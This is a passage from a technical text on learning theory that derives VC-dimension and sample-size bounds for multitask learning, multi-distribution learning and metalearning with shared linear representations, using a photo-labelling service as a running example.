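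V is therefore at least half the sum of the two, (dk + kt + k + t)/2. Together with the upper bound, this proves that V is of order dk + kt.

We can get a slightly better bound by combining the two. Give each of the first k tasks all d + 1 inputs, and give each of the remaining t − k tasks only the origin and the first k unit vectors. Choose B to suit the first k tasks. All their scores are at least 0.5 away from zero, so we can change the entries of B a little without changing any label, and a small change is enough to make the first k columns linearly independent. These columns are the features of the first k unit vectors. Because they are independent, each remaining task can choose weights that produce any scores it wants there, and a threshold that gives the right label at the origin. The class therefore shatters

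k(d + 1) + (t − k)(k + 1) = dk + kt − k² + t

positions.

For the photo service with a thousand users, d = 1000 and k = 10, this lower bound is 20,900 and the upper bound is 168,000. Without a shared representation, V would be t(d + 1) = 1,001,000, so sharing reduces the VC dimension by a factor of about 6 to 48. The range is wide because of the constant 8 in the upper bound, which is a by-product of the proof and not an estimate of the true value.

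### Comparison with the number of parameters

The combined lower bound also equals the number of free parameters. The weight vectors c_1, …, c_t form the rows of a t × d matrix, which is the product of A, whose rows are a_1, …, a_t, and B. Each row of the product is a combination of the k rows of B, so its rank is at most k.

A and B together have kt + dk entries, but different pairs can give the same product. If we replace the k features by k independent mixtures of them, each task can adjust its weights to compensate, and no prediction changes. The k mixtures form an invertible k × k matrix, so k² of the parameters are redundant, which leaves dk + kt − k² degrees of freedom. Counting by rows gives the same number. The first k weight vectors can be anything, which takes dk numbers, and each of the other t − k is a combination of those, which takes k numbers. With the t thresholds, the total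 is dk + kt − k² + t.

V can be larger than this. Suppose the inputs lie in the plane and the tasks share a single feature, so d = 2 and k = 1. Each task then has a line that separates its positive inputs from its negative ones, and all the lines must be parallel. With two tasks there are 2 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 5 free parameters. If both tasks receive the three corners of a triangle as inputs, there are six positions to label. For any choice of labels, each task must either separate one corner from the other two or put all three on one side. If the tasks must separate different corners, we can choose the common direction of the lines so that these two corners lie at opposite ends of the triangle. The class therefore shatters the six positions, and V = 6.

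This also equals t(d + 1), although t is larger than k. The formula V = t(d + 1) is guaranteed up to t = k and in some cases holds for larger t, so the saving in VC dimension need not begin as soon as t passes k. If a third task has the same triangle and needs to cut off the remaining corner, no common direction works, because along any direction one of the corners lies between the other two.

Khavari and Rabusseau (2021), in *Lower and Upper Bounds on the VC-Dimension of Tensor Network Models*, also found upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant, for classifiers whose inputs are matrices and whose weights form a matrix of limited rank. For d × d weight matrices of rank at most k, the VC dimension lies between kd and 20kd. An earlier bound for this class had an additional logarithmic factor. Multitask classifiers without thresholds are a special case, in which the input matrix has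 x in the row of its task and zeros elsewhere.

Counting parameters works for these classes because each label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the parameters. Goldberg and Jerrum (1993) give a more general rule, which *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) restates. If p real parameters describe a classifier, and s comparisons of polynomials of degree at most ℓ determine each label, the VC dimension is at most 2p·log₂(8eℓs). With one comparison of degree 2, this bound is about 11 per parameter, slightly looser than the 8 above. The bound grows only logarithmically with the degree, so it stays roughly proportional to the number of parameters even for polynomials of fairly high degree.

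The rule can fail when the classifier isn't built from polynomials of limited degree. The classifier sign(sin(bx)) has a single parameter b, but its VC dimension is infinite because, for suitably chosen points, we can get any labeling by choosing b. As b grows, the sine changes sign more and more often, while a polynomial of fixed degree can change sign only a limited number of times.

The number of parameters can also be far too high an estimate. A table of +1s and −1s with N rows and N columns describes N classifiers on N inputs. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) cites examples by Alon, Haussler and Welzl in which these classifiers have VC dimension 2, but the number of dimensions needed to represent them as halfspaces grows without limit with N.

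With k features, a score is a sum of k terms, each from a simple class, but the complexity of the sum can be more than k times that of one term. Srebro and colleagues show this with a counterexample. They measure complexity by the pseudodimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical values. They number all finite sets of positive integers and assign two functions to each set. One is a steep exponential curve, and the other is the same curve with 1 added at every member of the set. The curves for different sets are so steep that these additions hardly affect where they cross, and the whole family, including all multiples of its functions, has pseudodimension at most five. But subtracting the first function from the second cancels the exponentials and leaves a function that is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. Because this works for every finite set, differences of two functions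 can produce every labelling of any number of points. The proof for linear representations therefore has to treat the whole score as one polynomial.

### The fixed cost and the marginal cost

The general theorem for composite classes turns V into a number of examples. In the agnostic setting, for a constant failure probability δ, the total is of order

nt ≈ (dk + kt)/ε²,

and dividing by t gives the number per task:

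n ≈ (dk/t + k)/ε².

The fixed cost is therefore of order dk/ε² examples, shared across the tasks, and the marginal cost is of order k/ε² examples per task. In the realizable setting, log(1/ε)/ε replaces 1/ε² in both. These formulas apply when there are more than k tasks. With k or fewer tasks, each one needs as many examples as it would alone.

If the photo service doubles the number of values that describe a photograph, the fixed cost doubles and the marginal cost stays the same. Doubling the number of features k doubles both costs, as does tightening ε enough to double the accuracy factor. The required accuracy therefore does not affect how the total divides between the representation and the classifiers. That division depends on how the number of tasks t compares with the input dimension d, and the two parts are about equal when t equals d.

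When k is close to d, dk overstates the fixed cost. The parameter count can be rewritten as

k(d − k) + t(k + 1),

where k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For d = 1000 and k = 10 this is 9,900, hardly different from dk = 10,000. But at k = d it is zero. The features then carry the same information as the input, there is no subspace to find, and each task pays for a full halfspace in d dimensions. The theorem remains correct in this case, because with more than k tasks the term kt is larger than k² and hides the difference. For planning, though, it is better to think of the fixed cost as the price of finding the right subspace.

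The same division between fixed and marginal cost appears beyond halfspaces. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) studies predictions about dynamical systems, with neural networks as the shared representation and a separate final layer for each task. In the notation used here, its error bound contains a term for the networks that shrinks as 1/√(nt), because examples from all tasks help train them, and a term of order √(k/n) for the final layers. Adding tasks reduces only the first term. To bring the second below ε, each task needs about k/ε² examples, which is again the marginal cost.

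### Why more tasks cannot remove the marginal cost

The marginal cost remains even with a perfect representation, and the coin-toss argument behind the general lower bound shows how large it is. Suppose the service already has the correct B, with k = 10. Every user's photographs are drawn uniformly from eleven inputs whose features halfspaces can shatter, and separate coin tosses determine each user's labels.

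With five labelled photographs per user, the service has to guess the labels of at least six of the eleven inputs, so the expected error is at least 6/11 × 1/2, or about 27%. Labels from a million other users do not reduce this error, because each user's labels come from separate coin tosses. Adding users only tends to bring the average error closer to its expected value.

For smaller errors, adding one easy and very likely input, as in the single-task lower bound, raises the requirement to order k/ε examples per task in the realizable setting. The agnostic setting requires order k/ε². With very many tasks, V per task falls from d + 1 towards a number of order k, so sharing can reduce the examples per task by at most a factor of order d/k.

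The argument depends on allowing any halfspace in the feature space as the classifier for each task. If the tasks shared more than their features, the marginal cost could be lower. For the shared classifiers that Crammer and Mansour analysed, it is only of order log k. A shared linear representation alone does not lower the marginal cost, because two users with the same ten features can still weight them in unrelated ways.

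## Choosing the number of tasks and the examples per task

Dividing the VC dimension V of the composite class by the number of tasks gives the examples that each task must supply, up to a factor that depends on the accuracy. With up to k tasks, V/t is d + 1. With more, a convenient estimate comes from counting parameters:

V/t ≈ dk/t + k + 1.

For the photo service, with d = 1000 and k = 10, the estimate gives the following budget.

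| Tasks | Shared part per task, dk/t | Own part per task, k + 1 | Requirement per task | Total, shared | Total, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | 1,001 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 11 | 909 | 11 | 920 | 10,121 | 11,011 |
| 100 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 11,100 | 100,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 21,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 120,000 | 10,010,000 |

Up to ten tasks, the requirement stays at 1,001, because each task can have its own row of B.

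When the number of tasks t is between k and d, almost all the examples required per task go toward learning the shared representation, and this part falls as 1/t. Going from 10 users to 100 raises the total by only 1,090 examples, or about 12 per added user, while a single user learned alone would need about as many as all 90 added users combined.

The shared and own parts are equal at dk/(k + 1) tasks, which is close to d (909 here). Past that point the own part is larger, and adding more users does little for existing ones. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 users lowers the requirement from 21 examples per user to 12, and no number of users can lower it below 11.

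### Where sharing begins to pay

By the parameter count, sharing needs fewer examples than separate learning when

dk + kt + t < t(d + 1), that is, when t > dk/(d − k).

For the photo service, the break-even point is 10,000/990 ≈ 10.1 users, so sharing needs fewer examples in total from 11 users on. The saving is only about 8% at 11 users, but it grows as users are added.

The parameter count describes how the requirement scales, but it isn't a proven upper bound. The upper bound that Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved is eight times as large, and with that constant the condition becomes

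8(dk + kt + t) < t(d + 1), that is, t > 8dk/(d − 8k − 7).

The break-even point is 80,000/913 ≈ 87.6 users, so a saving is guaranteed only with 88 or more. At 100 users, the proven requirement is 888 examples per task, 11% below separate learning, while the parameter count suggests a ninefold saving.

If d is at most 8k + 7, the proven bound never falls below the cost of separate learning, however many tasks there are. With ten features, this means there is no proven saving for inputs of 87 dimensions or fewer. The true break-even point is probably much closer to 11 than to 88, since the factor 8 is a by-product of the proof. The theorem does not guarantee a saving with 30 tasks, so expecting one depends on the scaling.

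### Accuracy, and limits on n or t

To convert these figures into numbers of examples, we multiply them by log(1/ε)/ε in the realizable setting and by 1/ε² in the agnostic setting. The factors are about 23 and 100 for ε = 0.1, and about 460 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The agnostic setting, which does not assume that a perfect classifier exists, therefore needs about 4 times as many examples at ε = 0.1 and about 22 times as many at ε = 0.01. Both factors apply equally to shared and separate learning, so they don't change the break-even points.

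The next table gives the examples per task for ε = 0.1, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on δ.

| Tasks | Requirement before the factor | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 211 | 4,900 | 21,100 |
| 100 | 111 | 2,600 | 11,100 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 480 | 2,100 |
| 2,500 | 15 | 350 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 280 | 1,200 |
| no limit | 11 | 250 | 1,100 |

The number of tasks is often fixed, and the table then gives n directly. A hospital group with 50 sites cannot create more sites, so each site has to label more data.

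In other cases n is limited, because users lose patience, and the table works in the other direction. In the agnostic setting, the number of tasks must be at least

t ≥ dk / (nε² − k − 1).

If each user labels at most 1,500 photographs, the service needs 2,500 users. At 1,200 photographs it needs 10,000. At 1,100 the denominator is zero and no number of users is enough, so the service has to accept a larger error or use fewer features. When the limit is just above 1,100, a few more labels per user can reduce the number of users needed by thousands.

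### A fixed number of labels

Suppose the service can pay for a million labels in total and wants to know how many users to serve. In the agnostic setting, the average excess error is about √(V/1,000,000), again ignoring constants. This is 0.100 with 10 users, 0.105 with 100, 0.145 with 1,000 and 0.35 with 10,000. Serving a hundred users instead of ten hardly affects accuracy, but somewhere past a thousand, each user gets too few labels.

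Some tasks may be there only to help train the representation, and nobody needs a good classifier for them. For such tasks n can be very small. Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, worked out how small for linear regression, where the labels are numbers. They measured the error by the largest angle between the learned k-dimensional subspace and the true one. If the data represent all k directions about equally, the squared error is of order

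(dk/N)·(1 + k/n),

where N = nt is the total number of examples. While n is well above k, only the total matters. Once n falls below k, spreading the same labels over more tasks makes the representation worse. With N = 100,000, d = 1000 and k = 10, the formula gives 0.11 for 1,000 tasks with 100 examples each, 0.20 for 10,000 tasks with 10 each, and 0.60 for 50,000 tasks with 2 each. Niu and colleagues therefore advise a manager with a fixed budget to prefer a sufficient number of "elephant" clients to a crowd of "squirrels".

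Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, found the same threshold for binary classification with Gaussian inputs, and proved that no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor. They explain the threshold by comparing signal and noise. An estimate of a task's weight vector from n examples has a variance of about 1/n in each coordinate. A weight vector of length 1 spread over k directions has a squared component of about 1/k in each. When n is below k, the noise in every task is larger than the signal, and averaging over tasks removes the noise less efficiently.

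The penalty applies only to the helpers. Users who need their own classifier must supply at least order k/ε examples anyway, which keeps them above the threshold.

An earlier study, *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?* (Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021), examined the same trade-off with a different kind of sharing. It used *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), in which tasks share a starting point and a few steps of training adapt the model to each task. The study fixed the total number of labels and varied the number per task. As the total grew, the best number per task stayed constant, at about 7 on the image benchmark CIFAR-FS and about 10 on *mini*-ImageNet, so additional labels should go to more tasks. This result is for accuracy on new tasks. If the list of tasks is closed, additional labels can only provide more examples for each task.

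### Unequal sample sizes

The multitask theorem assumes n examples from every task, but real users supply different numbers of examples. The proof by swapping examples within a task still works when task j has its own number n_j, but it then bounds an average in which each task is weighted in proportion to its examples. A user who supplied 10 of 100,000 photographs has a weight of one ten-thousandth, so the guarantee is almost uninformative about that user.

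The shared representation tolerates considerable imbalance in sample sizes across tasks. In the regression setting of Niu and colleagues, with t tasks and k features, the data can still represent all directions about equally when the largest sample is up to about √(t/k) times the average. For 1,000 tasks and ten features, that is a factor of ten, up to a constant.

Whether a user gains from joining depends on how much data they already have. Learning alone from n_j examples gives an error of order √(d/n_j). With the shared representation, the error is of order √(dk/N) + √(k/n_j), provided the average task has more than k examples. Sharing is better only if n_j is well below N/k. If 1,000 users have 100,000 examples between them and k = 10, a user with more than about 10,000 examples gains nothing from joining, although everyone else would benefit from that user's data. A service may have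 to offer its largest contributors some other reason to take part.

When sample sizes can be chosen, equal numbers are the natural default for similar tasks, and Cioba and colleagues proved that they are optimal for MAML on linear regression tasks with the same noise and input variability. When they trained on hard tasks alone, the best plan used more examples per task than for easy tasks. But when they trained on a mix of easy and hard tasks, giving more of the data to the easy ones worked better, presumably because what a model learns from them carries over to the hard ones.

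Labels may also cost more for some tasks than for others. *Label Budget Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) considers how to divide a fixed budget among image tasks when a label for task j costs c_j. It also reports that labelling different images for each task works better than labelling the same images for every task. The bounds suggest a rough rule for dividing the budget. Once the representation is good, the agnostic excess error of task j is of order √(k/n_j). Minimising the average of these errors for a fixed budget makes n_j proportional to c_j^(−2/3), so a task whose labels cost eight times as much should get a quarter as many.

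### From the average to every task

All the sample sizes so far are chosen to keep the average error across tasks low. In the realizable setting, an average error of ε over t tasks still allows a single task to have an error of tε, up to a maximum of 1.

But there can't be many such tasks. If more than half of them had errors above 2ε, the average would exceed ε. This observation leads to a procedure that goes back to work by Avrim Blum and colleagues in 2017, and which Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, use as their template:

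1. Learn all the tasks together to an average error of ε.
2. Test each classifier on fresh examples from its own task, and keep those that pass. At least half of them will have an error of at most 2ε.
3. Collect new data for the remaining tasks only, and repeat.

A thousand tasks need at most ten rounds. Blum and colleagues designed the procedure for tasks that share a whole classifier, but in the realizable setting the same reasoning applies to tasks that share only a representation. Each round learns a new representation for the remaining tasks. In the worst case the rounds involve 1,000, 500, 250 tasks and so on down to one, and the parameter counts add up to about 103,000, compared with 21,000 for the average guarantee and 1,001,000 for separate learning. To bring every task's error down to ε instead of 2ε, each round must reach an average error of ε/2, which more than doubles the number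 of examples. The total is then roughly a quarter of what separate learning needs, and the tests add comparatively few examples.

This is consistent with the example of Bairaktari and colleagues, in which one odd task needs as many examples as it would if learned alone. The odd task fails every test, reaches the last round and gets those examples then. The saving comes from not giving that many examples to every task, and it depends on being able to go back to particular users for more.

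### One classifier for all tasks

Theorists have studied guarantees for every task mostly in *multi-distribution learning*. It involves a different form of sharing, in which the tasks have no predictors of their own and a single classifier g has to serve all t distributions. The aim is

max over j of err(P_j, g) ≤ min over g* of max over j of err(P_j, g*) + ε,

where g* ranges over a class of VC dimension d, such as the halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions. This would suit a detector that decides whether a photograph contains a face at all and must work for every user's camera. It would not suit naming friends. If two users want opposite labels for the same photographs, any single classifier has an error of at least one half for one of them, and the guarantee is then worth nothing.

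When the learner has to fix equal sample sizes in advance, the total it needs is of order dt/ε², as Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, explain. One distribution may contain all the difficult inputs, and without knowing which, the learner has to take enough from each. With *on-demand sampling*, the learner looks at the results so far and decides where to draw the next examples. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that the total then falls to order

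(d + t)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound by Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao. The fixed cost is d/ε², the price of learning one classifier on one distribution. The marginal cost is 1/ε², which is what it takes to measure the classifier's error on a further distribution to within ε.

The usual method treats learning as a game. An adversary starts by giving the distributions equal weights. In each round, the learner finds a classifier with a low error on the weighted mixture and measures its error on each distribution, and the adversary then raises the weights of the distributions with high errors. After the last round, the learner answers each query with a classifier picked at random from all the rounds. Any one classifier may do badly on some distribution, but the changing weights prevent them from all failing on the same one.

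In the agnostic setting, the game takes about 1/ε² rounds. With fresh data of order (d + t)/ε² in each, the total would be of order (d + t)/ε⁴. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reusing examples across rounds. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reached nearly the same bound independently, by having the algorithm call itself with looser targets to keep the errors on different distributions close together. For d = t = 1000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the progress looks like this:

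| Method | Order of the total | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples, fixed in advance | dt/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022 | (d + t)/ε² + dt/ε | 10,200,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + t/ε² | 10,100,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + t)/ε² | 200,000 |

The random choice at the end matters because Zhang and colleagues also proved that a learner that must return one fixed classifier from the class needs at least order dt/ε² examples in the worst case, even with on-demand sampling. That brings the example back to 100 million. A service that wants the saving has to accept that the same photograph may get different answers on different occasions, or look for a fixed rule outside the class, such as a majority vote over several classifiers. Majority votes achieve the saving in the realizable setting.

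Part of the difficulty lies in finding a compromise between distributions. Awasthi and colleagues already had a bound close to (d + t)/ε² for the case in which each distribution may have its own classifier from the class. Even there, label noise makes a guarantee for every distribution expensive. Hanashiro and colleagues studied distributions that share a best classifier but whose labels are wrong with a constant probability, such as 25%. To get a low excess error on average, order d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithms. For a low excess error on every distribution, any method needs at least order

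d/ε + t·min(1/ε², d/ε).

With d = t = 1000 and ε = 0.1, this is 110,000 examples instead of 10,000. The extra examples are used to check the error on each distribution to within ε. If d is below 1/ε, the checks take as many examples as learning each distribution separately, so sharing doesn't reduce the total.

### How many rounds of sampling

On-demand sampling takes time because each round may require another request to users or annotators. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, determined how many rounds are necessary when one classifier serves all distributions. In the realizable setting, r rounds require about d·t^(c/r)/ε examples, where the constant c is between 1 and 2. Three rounds require on the order of (d√t + t)/ε examples, and about log t rounds are enough to reach the optimum, which is of order (d + t)/ε. For d = t = 1000,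 ignoring 1/ε and logarithms, one round requires about a million examples, three rounds 33,000, and about ten rounds 2,000.

Their lower-bound construction shows why two rounds are not enough for the optimum. Suppose that one of 1,000 users needs 1,000 examples, 32 users need about 32 each, and the rest need one or two. The service doesn't know in advance which users need more, and one user's examples contain no information about another's. In three rounds, it can take a few examples from everyone, then 32 from each of the 33 users who still have errors, and finally 1,000 from the one who remains, for a total of a few thousand. With only two rounds, it must take either 32 from everyone in the first round or 1,000 from each of the 33 users in the second, and either way it needs more than 30,000.

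For the agnostic setting, Haghtalab and colleagues gave an algorithm that reaches the optimal total number of examples in about √t rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The method of Zhang and colleagues takes about log(t)/ε² rounds. For 1,000 distributions and ε = 0.1, that is close to 700 rounds, compared with about 32 for √t. It remains open whether a much smaller number of rounds, such as log t, would also be enough in the agnostic setting.

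## Estimating the cost when new tasks will arrive later

The calculations so far cover a fixed list of tasks. The photo service also has to serve people who sign up next month, and preparing for such future tasks is called metalearning. No learner can be guaranteed to do well on a future task that has nothing in common with the earlier ones. The usual assumption, which goes back to Baxter's environment of tasks, is that the training tasks and the future tasks are all independent draws from one probability distribution Q.

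In the basic version of the problem, the learner receives n examples from each of t training tasks and returns only a representation ĥ. The measure of a representation h is the error of the best task-specific classifier that uses it, averaged over new tasks:

err(Q, h) = average over tasks P from Q of [ min over f of err(P, f∘h) ].

Aliakbarpour and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err(Q, ĥ) exceeds the lowest error of any h in H by at most ε. In the realizable setting that lowest error is zero, so a single representation in H allows a perfect classifier for every task that Q can produce.

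The definition refers to the *best* classifier for the new task, which somebody still has to find. A plan for future tasks therefore involves three quantities:

- t, the number of training tasks
- n, the examples from each training task
- n_new, the examples from the new task.

Once ĥ is fixed, a new task is an ordinary single-task problem in k dimensions, so n_new is of order k/ε² in the agnostic setting. The same figure is safe in the realizable setting, because ĥ is only approximately right and a new task may have no perfect classifier on top of it. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, a new user needs about 1,000 photographs, ignoring constants, compared with about 100,000 in the original 1,000 dimensions. The excess error is then up to 2ε, with up to ε from the representation and up to ε from the classifier.

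In multitask learning, n must be at least on the order of k/ε, because the learner must find a good classifier for every training task. A metalearner only has to learn a representation from the training tasks, so n can be much smaller than n_new.

### Baxter's estimate

In the a + b/t bound, a is the number of examples needed to learn one task-specific predictor, and b is the number needed to learn the representation. Baxter also proved in the same 1995 paper that about b training tasks with about a examples each are enough to find a representation that will probably suit new tasks from the same source. Each new task then needs of order a examples instead of a + b.

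The training total is of order *ab*, far more than the *a* + *b* examples needed to learn one task alone. Baxter accepted this because the service gathers the training examples only once, in advance. Each new task then needs about *b* fewer examples, so the savings match the training total after about *a* new tasks.

The theorem requires so many tasks because each task is a single draw from Q, however many examples it has. To rank representations by their average performance over Q, a learner needs about as many tasks as an ordinary learner needs examples to rank classifiers. The size of the class H therefore determines the number of tasks. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, the bounds on t and n both grow as 1/ε², and neither can be less than 64/ε², even for very simple classes. At ε = 0.1, that means at least 6,400 tasks with 6,400 examples each, or about 41 million examples in total.

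A good average over Q still allows poor results on some new tasks, but it limits how many. If the average best error on new tasks is 0.02, at most one new task in five can have a best error of 0.1 or more.

Baxter expected real problems to need fewer tasks than the theorem requires, because the theorem allows for the worst possible source. He tested this on a small problem. The inputs were rings of ten pixels with one to four adjacent pixels lit. The 14 tasks were all the non-trivial yes-or-no functions that depend only on how many pixels are lit. A network that had learned just one of these functions well contained a representation with a very small error on all 14. To learn even one function, the representation had to become nearly insensitive to position, which is half of the problem. Baxter also describes a larger experiment he did with Peter Bartlett, in which a measure of distance between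 images, trained on 400 Japanese characters, worked for learning 2,600 others.

### Thresholds: two examples per task

Baxter's bounds assume that each task has enough examples to judge how well a representation works on it. Aliakbarpour and colleagues asked how far the number of examples per task, n, can fall below that level. Their simplest case has a single feature.

Suppose all users agree on which of two photographs is sharper but disagree on how sharp one must be to be worth keeping. The representation gives each photograph a score b·x, where b is a vector of d weights, and each user keeps the photographs that score above a personal threshold. The service has two labelled photographs from each user.

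If a user kept both photographs or discarded both, every b is consistent with the labels. If the user kept one and discarded the other, b is consistent only if the kept photograph x₊ scores higher than the discarded one x₋, meaning b·(x₊ − x₋) is positive. Finding a b that meets this condition for every such user amounts to learning a halfspace through the origin from one difference vector per user. These halfspaces have VC dimension d, so by the ordinary single-task bound, about d·log(1/η)/η users are enough to find a b that puts a new user's pair in the wrong order with probability at most η.

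But the aim is a low classification error, so we need to relate classification errors to ordering errors. If the best threshold for b on some task has error c, then b puts two random examples from that task in the wrong order with probability at least c². To see why, let ρ be the share of photographs that the user keeps. For every threshold, plot the fraction of kept photographs above it against the fraction of discarded photographs above it. A threshold that misses a fraction u of the kept photographs and admits a fraction v of the discarded ones has error ρu + (1 − ρ)v, which is at least c. The curve therefore stays out of a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, with sides c/ρ and c/(1 − ρ) and area c²/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). The area above the curve is at least as large as this triangle, and it equals the probability that a random discarded photograph scores at least as high as a random kept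 one. Two random examples include one of each kind with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), and multiplying this by the area above the curve gives at least c².

So it is enough to set η = ε², and the number of training tasks is of order

t ≈ d·log(1/ε)/ε², with n = 2.

For d = 1000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 230,000 users, ignoring constant factors. Together, the users' photographs determine the score, even though no single user has supplied enough to locate a threshold.

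### Linear representations: k + 2 examples per task

With k features and a full halfspace for each task, small samples carry less information. Halfspaces can label k + 1 points in k dimensions in every possible way if the points do not all lie in one hyperplane. With ten features, eleven labelled photographs from each user are therefore compatible with practically every representation. Aliakbarpour and colleagues conclude that metalearning is impossible with k + 1 examples per task without an added assumption such as a margin.

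With one more example, k + 2 in all, a sample can contradict a representation, because halfspaces cannot produce every labelling of k + 2 points (Radon's theorem). If the points are in general position, exactly two of the 2^(k+2) labellings are inseparable. For the corners of a square, these are the two labellings in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

Larger contradictions always contain small ones. Paul Kirchberger proved in 1903 that if no hyperplane separates a finite labelled set in k dimensions, the set has a subset of k + 2 points that no hyperplane separates. Aliakbarpour and colleagues call such a subset a *non-realizability certificate*. For thresholds, certificates have size 2, since any inseparable set includes a pair in the wrong order. Bousquet and colleagues had earlier studied this certificate size as the "dual Helly number" of a class. It is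 distinct from the VC dimension and can be much larger or much smaller, depending on the class.

For each candidate matrix B, the learner counts the training tasks whose k + 2 examples are inseparable after B maps them to features. It then picks a B with the lowest count. In the realizable setting, the true B has a count of zero.

The proof that this works has two steps. The first generalizes from training tasks to new tasks. We treat the entire sample of a task as one data point. Each B acts as a classifier of such points, which outputs +1 if the sample is separable and −1 if it is not, and the correct label is always +1. With t tasks we have t data points, and the usual VC bound applies to this class of classifiers.

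Its VC dimension is of order dk². The proof extends the argument that used Warren's theorem for the composite class. A labelled sample is strictly separable if and only if some subset of at most k + 1 points determines a hyperplane that puts every point of the sample on its correct side by a fixed amount. For each subset, this condition depends on the signs of a few polynomials in the dk entries of B. A sample of n points has at most 2ⁿ subsets, and the VC dimension depends on the number of polynomials only through its logarithm, so it is of order dk·n, which is dk² for n = k + 2.

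### The subsampling argument

The second step goes from inseparability to error. Suppose B is a poor representation for some task, so that even the best halfspace on its features has error c. How often will k + 2 examples reveal this? They are far too few to estimate an error rate. The proof gets around the difficulty with a thought experiment:

1. Imagine drawing a much larger sample of N examples, with N = 16·(k + 1)·ln(16/c)/c. By the textbook condition for a single task, no halfspace fits all of them, with probability at least 1/2.
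2. By Kirchberger's theorem, an inseparable large sample contains at least one inseparable set of k + 2 examples.
3. Now pick k + 2 of the N examples at random. This has the same distribution as drawing k + 2 examples directly. The random choice hits the certificate with probability at least one over the number of subsets of size k + 2.

The chance that k + 2 examples expose B is therefore at least one half divided by the number of such subsets. This bound is of order (c/log(1/c))^(k+2), up to constants inside the bracket. A convexity argument extends it from one task to the average over Q. If the learner makes inseparable samples rare enough among new tasks, the average error is below ε.

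The two steps together give the number of training tasks:

t ≈ dk²·(log(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2), with n = k + 2.

The number of tasks grows only linearly with the input dimension d but exponentially with the number of features k. For d = 1000 and ε = 0.1, before constants:

| Features k | Examples per task | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 5 | 5.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 7 | 8.6 × 10¹³ |
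| 10 | 12 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |

The photo service would need about 10²¹ users. The constants matter more than usual here because they are also raised to the power k + 2. With the constants from the proof, the number exceeds 10⁴⁵.

Much of this comes from the third step of the thought experiment, which allows for the large sample containing only one certificate, although a bad representation usually produces many. But some exponential growth is unavoidable for a learner that only checks separability. If a representation's features have nothing to do with the labels, the labels behave like coin tosses. With k = 10, only two of the 4,096 labellings of twelve points in general position are inseparable, so only about one task in 2,048 reveals that even this worthless representation is bad.

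Aliakbarpour and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why developers of foundation models (large models trained on broad data) benefit from adding many very small data sources. Even a few examples from each of many groups can improve the representation for everyone. The theorem supports this in principle, but it requires too many tasks to show that any actual collection of small sources is sufficient.

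### More examples per task, fewer tasks

With enough examples per training task, a poor representation fails on most of the tasks for which it is poor, and the exponential factor disappears. In the realizable setting, about k·log(1/ε)/ε examples per task reduce the number of tasks needed to order dk²·log²(1/ε)/ε². For the photo service, this means about 230 photographs from each of 53 million users.

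In the agnostic setting, separability is no longer a useful test, because even the right representation leaves some samples inseparable. The learner instead computes, for each B and each task, the lowest training error that any halfspace achieves on that task's sample, and picks the B with the lowest average. Each task now needs about k/ε² examples, so that its training error reflects its true error. The pseudodimension of these lowest-error functions is of order dkn, up to logarithms. With n ≈ k/ε², and another factor of 1/ε² for estimating an average over tasks, the number of tasks is

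t ≈ dk²/ε⁴,

again up to logarithms. That is about a billion users for the photo service, or nearly three billion with the logarithms included.

### Returning a procedure instead of a representation

All these learners are *proper*, meaning they return a representation from H. An *improper* metalearner may return any procedure that turns the examples of a new task into a classifier. This freedom greatly reduces the number of training tasks needed.

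The service stores all its training data. When a new user arrives with n labelled photographs, it runs a multitask learner on all t + 1 tasks and gives the new user the classifier for their task. It repeats the whole computation for the next user.

A multitask guarantee covers only the average error, so the learner could still do badly on the new task. The procedure therefore puts the new task at a random position in the list. Because all t + 1 tasks are independent draws from Q, the learner cannot distinguish the new one from the others, and the expected error on the new task equals the expected average error over the list. Without the random position, a learner could meet its average target while always doing badly on the last task, which would be the new one.

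By this argument, a multitask learner with excess error ε and failure probability ε gives a metalearner whose expected excess error is at most 2ε. The sample size follows from the VC dimension of the composite class for t + 1 tasks. For linear classes, it is enough to have

n ≈ k·log(1/ε)/ε² and t ≥ d.

The new task also supplies n examples, so the next user needs as many examples as each existing user. The following table compares the four options for d = 1000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, including logarithmic factors but omitting constants.

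| Setting and output | Examples per training task | Training tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, representation, fewest examples per task | 12 | 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²² |
| Realizable, representation | 230 | 5 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Agnostic, representation | 1,200 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Agnostic, procedure | 2,300 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁶ |

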